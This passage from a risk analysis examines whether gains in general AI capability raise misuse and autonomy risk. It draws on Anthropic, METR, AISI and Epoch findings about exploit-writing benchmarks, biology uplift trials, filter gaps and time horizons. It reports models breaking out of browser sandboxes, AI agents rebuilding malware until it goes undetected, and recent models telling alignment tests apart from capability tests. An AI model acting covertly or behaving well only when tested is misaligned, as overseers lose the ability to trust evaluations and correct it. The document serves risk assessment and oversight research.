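| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
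| Second internal test suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Opus 4.6 was more capable overall than Opus 4.5 but did worse on three of the six tasks. Mythos Preview, a much bigger advance, did better than Opus 4.6 on all six. The software around the model could matter as much as the version. With an experimental set-up, Opus 4.6 made the low-level code 427 times faster, a larger speedup than Mythos Preview achieved with the standard set-up.

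Versions of a model can differ even within a single training run. Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4.5 from different stages of training, and according to its *System Card* (2025), some did better on biological and other weapons tests, while others did better on cyber or autonomy tests. The company therefore assessed the model on the highest score that any snapshot had reached, which was cautious and avoided having to guess which snapshot was the most dangerous overall.

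### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of general and dangerous capabilities improving together. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it to the public, largely because of its cyber skills. Instead, the company gave access to partners that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require this restriction.

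The general gain was large. Anthropic measured it with its own version of the ECI, calculated from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Judging by the company's chart, Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At Anthropic's previous pace of 15 or 16 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. The company also fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The second was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company placed the break. The range is wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, which made its score uncertain.

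In cybersecurity, the largest change was in writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning.

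Almost all of the 181 successful Firefox attempts relied on the same two flaws, so they were not 181 different attacks. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the new model still did better than the older ones. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and did so unreliably.

Outside testers saw a substantial but less extreme improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended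 target.

Carlini and colleagues did not explicitly train the model for these skills. They describe the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements make the model better at both fixing and exploiting flaws. If that is right, a developer can produce a dangerous capability without trying to, and a rule requiring review only of models with specialised cyber training would have missed this model.

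The attribution is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it because they cannot inspect Anthropic's training data. The word "explicitly" also leaves room for indirect training, since ordinary programming practice includes finding bugs, reading crash reports and managing memory, which make up much of an exploit writer's work. The case is therefore strong evidence that coding gains carry over to hacking. It is weaker evidence that general capability gains carry over to every dangerous field, because code, reasoning and autonomy are more closely related to hacking than to, say, growing a virus.

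### Was the cyber leap bigger than the general one?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several cyber benchmarks and was released without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to measurement. Several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability.

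Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a separate index, using the same approach as for the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

On Anthropic's general index, Mythos Preview made six months' worth of progress in two, which puts it about four months ahead of the general trend. That lead falls inside Epoch's interval for cyber. The comparison is weak evidence because the two estimates use different benchmarks, and one covers only Anthropic's models while the other covers the whole industry. But it is consistent with cyber skill having advanced no faster than general capability. The leap in cyber may look enormous because the model passed the point where its exploits start to work.

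Cyber skills did not all improve by the same amount either. Epoch considers it clear that models got better at writing exploits, but uncertain whether they got better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to 100 million dollars' worth of free model use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which had been heavily checked and already scanned by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one flaw, and a minor one.

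### The same gain in biology

Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos Preview show much less change. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later added results from two harder cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which make the contrast sharper:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of a browser engine, out of 41 (ExploitBench) | 0 | 21 |
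| Flaws exploited in widely used software, out of 898 (ExploitGym) | 15 | 157 |
| Known flaws reproduced (CyberGym, score from 0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task, first version | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task, second version | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.483 | 0.574 |

Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on another test, in which models design DNA that could evade screening by companies that make it to order. Biologists and other experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview typically rated its usefulness 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. They praised its summaries of research across fields but found that it proposed over-complicated plans and stated guesses as confidently as facts. Anthropic concluded that the model was more capable in biology but that its profile was "effectively similar"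 for the purposes of its risk assessment.

That conclusion is about risk, and the biology results show more improvement than they first appear to. The second virology task was nearly saturated, so its score had little room to rise. The questions with images had more room, and the score on them rose by 9 percentage points, from a level already more than twice the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos Preview was also the first model to come close to leading specialists at designing RNA sequences with a desired function. Its average result placed it in the top quarter of 57 people who had attempted the task.

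Opus 4.5 shows more clearly how automated tests can miss a change. Anthropic reported substantial improvements in reasoning, mathematics and vision over earlier Claude models, but on the company's biology tests the new model only matched or slightly outperformed Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. From those tests alone, a reviewer could have concluded that the general gain had not extended to biology. But Anthropic also ran a trial with human participants, who made fewer critical errors with Opus 4.5 than with the earlier models, although their plans still would not have worked. The company took the drop in errors as a sign of general progress.

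Smaller updates provide better examples of general gains with little effect on danger. Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on software engineering, while some of its biology results improved and others worsened. Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 without a consistent gain in AI research. But when an update is small, it is hard to tell whether a skill is unchanged or the test is too noisy to show a change. For example, Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 0.67 to 0.74, which removed nearly half of the apparent gap between it and Mythos Preview.

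### Can a skill appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous skills appeared this way, a smooth rise in general scores would give no warning of them.

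Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 60 per cent of the time, it will get the whole number right about 8 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, that rises to 59 per cent. Improving accuracy on each digit by half has raised the score more than sevenfold. Marks for individual digits would have shown steady progress.

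Some exploit benchmarks give partial credit, which allows a similar comparison. Carlini and colleagues run models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grade the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two grades, one in grade 3 and none above. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two grades, a handful in grades 3 and 4, and ten in grade 5. The new model therefore caused a little over twice as many low-grade crashes, but it also gained complete control of programs, which its predecessor never did in this test.

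ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting a browser engine into 16 capabilities. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, every model could trigger the engine's flaws, but models before Opus 4.6 got no further. Opus 4.6 could build some components of an exploit inside the engine's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox, which it did for more than half of the flaws. Cheng and colleagues call this step a "capability cliff".

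These results support both sides of the older dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that finer scoring reveals progress which an all-or-nothing score hides. But an attacker needs the whole exploit to work, because one that fails to escape the sandbox does not give control of the browser. A sudden jump in scores that comes from the scoring method is therefore still a real jump in danger if the method matches what an attacker needs.

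A model's score can be misleading when the model lacks the ability to complete one step of an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws. Anthropic's explanation, based on a few transcripts, is that the model could identify these flaws as the most promising and wasted its attempts on them because it could not finish the attack. A single improvement may be enough to raise such a model's score substantially.

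AISI has also noted that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. It later tested a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview on the same simulated company network, and the newer snapshot finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier snapshot had never done. A developer that tested only the earlier snapshot would have underestimated the model it gave to its partners.

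Scoring partial progress on exploits could have given some warning of what Mythos Preview would do, since Opus 4.6 had already started to build the components of browser exploits. But in April 2026 no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out in the weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

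## Does a more capable model make misuse more likely or more harmful?

A model's dangerous skills do no harm until someone uses them. A better score leads to more misuse only if the model gives better help, someone puts that help into practice, the attempt gets past every other obstacle, and defenders fail to stop it. A small gain could make a difference at any of these steps, but any of them could also prevent it from having an effect.

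When an attack has many steps, small gains at each step can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has ten steps and a model's user has an 80 per cent chance of getting through each. The whole plan works about 11 per cent of the time. If a slightly better model raises each chance to 82 per cent, the plan works about 14 per cent of the time, an increase of more than a quarter. This assumes that the model helps with every step, and the plan's chance of success would barely change if it helped with only one.

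Researchers can test part of this chain with trials that measure a model's uplift.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

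The study's main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with a model and 55.3 per cent without one, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

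Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have moderately reduced the likelihood of success or more than doubled it. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence that the effect is not huge, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

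The result surprised most experts, because models had done so well on written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices entirely on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with technical backgrounds did coding and multi-step tasks. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models clearly gave novices knowledge they could use on these tasks, but much less of that knowledge led to successful laboratory work.

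Records from Active Site's trial show that the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, an error that general improvement should reduce. But a somewhat higher reasoning score would do little about the other limits on the models' usefulness. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

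### Comparing one version with the next

Active Site's trial began with models such as Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the model group could use all of them, so we can't tell from the results whether a newer version helped more than an older one.

A trial designed to answer that question would have to be very large. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and biology experts what would happen if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast was that 7 per cent of people with models would complete the core tasks. Researchers would need roughly 2,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5.2 to 7 per cent. They would need fewer if they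 measured how far people get instead of whether they finish. METR suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers run in between.

Developers' own trials are smaller and mostly test planning on paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with running such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards.

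Anthropic's later trials do compare successive versions. The company asked biologists with PhDs, none of them weapons experts, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail:

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
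| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People did slightly worse with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was the more capable model overall. The comparison is imperfect because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. Mythos Preview, a much larger advance, reduced the average number of errors by more than two. Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's advantage over the internet-only group significant, but doesn't say the same of its advantage over Opus 4.6. Because the groups were so small, only a large gain is likely to be visible.

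The best protocol produced with either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview still contained two critical errors. The improvement makes no difference to a novice who follows the protocol exactly, because they would still fail, but it could matter a great deal to someone skilled enough to notice and correct the errors.

Tests of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, suggest that people who already know a lot do gain more. Anthropic reports in its safety document for the model that people with more expertise got more help on chemistry tasks. In another exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a strategy for defending crops against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days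 without AI. No team worked without the model or with its predecessor, though, so the exercise can't show how much of the benefit was new.

On the automated tests for known biological weapons, Mythos 5 scored no higher than Mythos Preview: 0.77 against 0.81 on one long virology task, 0.91 against 0.94 on another, and 0.56 against 0.57 on questions with images. The virology scores supported keeping the existing safeguards but did not indicate that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than its predecessor. However, on a different automated test, Mythos 5 beat every other model that Anthropic tested at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly. Experts who probed the model also called it the strongest they had evaluated, and Anthropic concluded that it was close to the company's threshold for help with novel weapons.

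### Misuse outside the laboratory

Some of the most direct evidence on cyberattacks comes from real cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group linked to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, rebuild it until it went undetected. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

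Anthropic judges that lone operators can now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It bases this judgement about speed and scale on selected cases without a comparison group, so it can't show what the same criminals would have managed with the previous version of Claude. But the cases do show people using better help to cause actual harm. In biology, the known cases stop well short of harm. WDBO, an American radio station, reports that the same Anthropic document describes unnamed people trying to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

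Anthropic found malicious cyber activity involving only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos or Fable. The company cites the stronger safeguards on Mythos and Fable, though their misuse could also be harder to detect. Attackers did a lot of damage without using the most capable models available.

### Tiny gains, many users

The case for treating every gain as relevant to misuse relies on the number of people who use these models. Suppose 10,000 people a year use a model to try to break into computer networks, and 5 per cent succeed. If a new version raises the success rate to 5.2 per cent, there are 20 more successful break-ins a year. No trial of practical size would detect that change, so a finding of "no significant difference" between two versions can't refute the argument.

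In biology, far fewer people try, but one success could be catastrophic. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when the forecasters imagined a repeat of Active Site's trial in which 25 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory therefore only slightly more than doubled the estimated probability of such an outbreak.

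If the same relationship held for small changes, a model that made novices 10 per cent more likely to succeed would raise the risk by about 5 per cent, from 0.3 to roughly 0.315 per cent. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, that small increase in probability amounts to about 15 expected deaths a year, which few companies would call negligible.

These figures are very uncertain. A quarter of the forecasters had put the original risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a two-hundredfold range. They had also overestimated how much models would help in the first trial, with a median forecast of 27 per cent success compared with an actual rate of 5.2 per cent. Because a model has many users, a small gain probably adds some risk, but that doesn't show the added risk is large enough to overturn an earlier safety assessment.

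### Physical obstacles

One reply is that a lack of information rarely stops a would-be attacker. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, and most still failed. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic found through its own inquiries that models have so far had little effect on biotechnology development times because of physical bottlenecks.

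Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case in chemistry is weak evidence of how often people would succeed with viruses, but Active Site's results partly support the argument. Its researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected. Since experts misjudged which steps would stop people, it is risky to dismiss a capability gain because it doesn't help with the supposed bottleneck.

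An obstacle that the model can't affect reduces the harm but doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a capability gain. In the ten-step example, suppose that one step is physical, that 1 per cent of people get past it, and that the model improves the other nine as before. Overall success still rises by about a quarter, from about 0.13 to 0.17 per cent, but from a far lower starting point. The reply is therefore persuasive when attempts are rare and nearly all fail, but it is weak for cyberattacks, which often have no comparable physical step and are easy to repeat.

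A change that removes an obstacle to misuse may not show up as a gain in general capability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a new kind of input or output that helps people with laboratory work. It thinks such an ability could warrant thorough assessment even in a model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

### Safeguards

Developers can also respond that their safeguards work regardless of how capable the model is. Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because the model's better test results meant the company could no longer rule out it helping people who have basic scientific training develop weapons.

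Safeguards can make a model much less useful for misuse without changing its general capability. Anthropic released the model underlying Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers (programs that detect risky requests) that restrict access to advanced biology. An ordinary user of Fable 5 therefore gets much less help with dangerous tasks than someone with unrestricted access to Mythos 5.

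Risk can grow even when a safeguard remains equally effective. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If the model becomes 10 per cent more useful to the people who get through, the harm they do could rise by 10 per cent, and the filter would have to catch about 99.1 per cent to offset the increase. A better model may help to make this modest improvement, since Opus 4.1 refused more harmful requests than Opus 4 did.

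A general capability gain can also make a filter less protective, even if the filter itself doesn't change. Filters have to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones, and in biology the two overlap. Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom, and warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The better a model is at ordinary research, the more these attackers can get from requests that developers have good reason to allow.

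When Fable 5's biology classifiers block a request, the latest Opus model answers instead. An update to Opus may therefore improve the help that a blocked user gets, unless Opus's own safeguards refuse the request. A reviewer who considered only the most capable model would miss this effect.

Safeguards can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's flagship model advanced from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in that time, so the same gap could have allowed more effective help with misuse at the end than at the beginning.

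### Help for defenders

Defenders also use better models, and Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview before the public had a model of that strength. According to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, maintainers have patched old and serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD and Linux. An attacker who later gets an equally capable model can't use those flaws against anyone who has installed the patches.

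That condition matters because attackers race to exploit flaws that developers have fixed but users have not yet patched. Anthropic's misuse report describes criminals using AI to do this. The espionage group that kept rebuilding its malware shows the same problem for detection. Defenders used to set attackers back each time they learned to recognise a piece of malware, but an attacker may now be able to replace it faster than defenders can respond.

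A general capability gain helps defenders most if they get the model before attackers do and can act on what it finds, so it doesn't automatically favour defence. Acting on a finding in biology may mean developing, making and distributing a vaccine, which takes much longer than patching software. A developer who argues that a gain will favour defence should be able to say which defenders will benefit and how soon.

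### What rival models already offer

Marginal risk is the extra harm from releasing a model, given what people can already get elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help, is as easy to obtain and has no better safeguards, an attacker gains little from a new model that only matches it. A long review of the new model would then do little to prevent misuse.

Most uplift trials don't measure marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond that of the models already available. Anthropic compares its models with what people could do using the tools of 2023, which shows how far AI as a whole has changed the risk. A new version could produce a large uplift over that baseline but almost no more than its predecessor did. To estimate marginal risk, researchers would have to give the comparison group the best models already available, and give the other group those models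 plus the new one.

Two models can be equally easy to obtain but differ in how dangerous they are. For Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined state might obtain the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it, but did not think the risk of such access was higher than for other models on the market. If Mythos 5 is better at biology than those models, the same chance of a state obtaining it means greater expected harm.

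Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. While developers hold such models back, the first to release one can't claim that the public already has access to the same capabilities.

The marginal risk of each release can also stay small while the total risk grows. If two companies take turns releasing a model slightly better than the other's, each can truthfully report that it has added very little risk. Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covering absolute as well as marginal risk, which makes this growth easier to see.

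## Does a more capable model pose more risk when it acts on its own?

Unlike misuse, autonomy risk doesn't require a person who wants to cause harm. A model that works for hours without supervision can do damage by making a mistake, taking a reckless shortcut, or pursuing aims its developer never intended. Researchers call this last problem misalignment. The possible damage depends partly on how long the model can work before it fails, and a small gain in capability can lengthen that time considerably.

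### How small gains compound over a long task

Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps that the model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
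|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

When mistakes are rare, halving a model's error rate at each step roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. Yet an improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent would be hard to detect on a benchmark that tested the steps one at a time. A developer would have to ask each version about 4,700 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

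The same arithmetic partly explains why METR's time horizons rise exponentially with ECI scores. If every step had a slope of 1 and mistakes were rare, a gain of 0.2 of the index's original units would lengthen time horizons by about 22 per cent, but in METR's data it corresponds to a doubling. Either the steps in METR's tasks are much more sensitive to capability, or better models also improve in some other way, such as recovering from mistakes.

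Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the formula and point out that it assumes independent steps of equal difficulty and no self-correction. Real models break both assumptions, with opposite effects. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy notices and repairs half of its mistakes, one step in 200 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the model can handle 138 steps instead of 69. If it repairs nine in ten, it can handle 693. A model that gets better at checking its own work can therefore take on much longer tasks without becoming more accurate at any single step. Self-correction doesn't help with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

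The steps aren't independent either, because early mistakes can lead to later ones. If accuracy fell from 99 to 97 per cent after the first 30 steps, the model would reach only about 43 steps.

Sinha and colleagues tested how much this matters with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

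To find out why, the team edited the record of each model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did on turn 100. Accuracy also fell when the record contained no errors, so the length of the conversation caused part of the decline. Larger models were just as prone to repeating the pattern of their own mistakes, but models that reason before they answer were not.

Reasoning greatly increased the number of steps models could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without it, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If the simple formula held and each model succeeded half the time at these lengths, Claude's accuracy per step would be about 99.84 per cent and GPT-5's about 99.97 per cent. A difference of about an eighth of a percentage point would then account for a fivefold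 difference in length.

The experiment provides little evidence about planning or judgement, because adding up numbers is very different from running a research project or attacking a network. But it does show that short tests can greatly understate how much longer a new version can work without failing.

### How long models can work alone

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a version released one month after its predecessor would handle tasks about 21 per cent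 longer.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the measured horizon were 40 hours, the true horizon could be 17 or 92 hours.

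Each doubling of a model's time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

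These figures mostly describe tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the work in METR's update that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that, even in programming, software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

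Poor judgement probably limits elaborate schemes more than crude damage, since deleting a database takes little judgement. The time horizon also overstates what a model could do reliably, because it allows failure half the time. Those are poor odds for a model trying to do something forbidden without anyone noticing. Under the simple formula, a task has to be 69 times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50 to 99 per cent, so a horizon of 40 hours shrinks to about 35 minutes. Thousands of copies working at once could still produce some successes, but they would also produce many failures for people to notice.

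### Safe because it is unable

Developers can use such limits to make an inability argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on misalignment with one. The first of its eight claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do much harm without people noticing. Later claims concern how the models tend to behave and how well the company's safeguards would limit harm.

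Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

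If the reviewers are right, Anthropic's conclusion depends most on the one part of its case that every capability gain weakens. Becoming more capable does not in itself make a model less honest, so an argument based on the model's good behaviour stays about as strong as it was.

How much a capability gain weakens the inability argument depends on how far the model is from being able to carry out a harmful project. If the project would take a skilled person 1,000 hours and the model has a horizon of 40 hours, one doubling every 3.6 months would bring the horizon to 1,000 hours in about 17 months. One monthly update would close a small part of that gap, and it would be hard to justify a full review on those grounds alone. But if the measured horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the wait could be anywhere from 12 to 21 months. The inability argument depends on absolute task length, which is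 the least certain part of METR's measurements. A sudden jump in ability, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case, would also shorten the wait.

As a model becomes more capable, it also becomes harder to show that it can't do something, because the developer needs a test that the model fails. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results were consistent with the existing trend. These are reasonable grounds, but they are weaker evidence than a clear failure on a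 relevant task.

Anthropic had faced the same difficulty earlier in the year. Its February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, argued that the report did not adequately support this claim. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

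An advantage of the inability argument is that it doesn't require knowing what a model is inclined to do. The alternative is to show that the model behaves well. In a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, METR reports that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds of test apart, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

### When models speed up AI research

A general capability gain can also raise risk without the model doing anything harmful. If models do more of the work of building their successors, capabilities advance faster, and safety assessments go out of date sooner. Anthropic's policy therefore includes a threshold for AI research.

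*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI was helping much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

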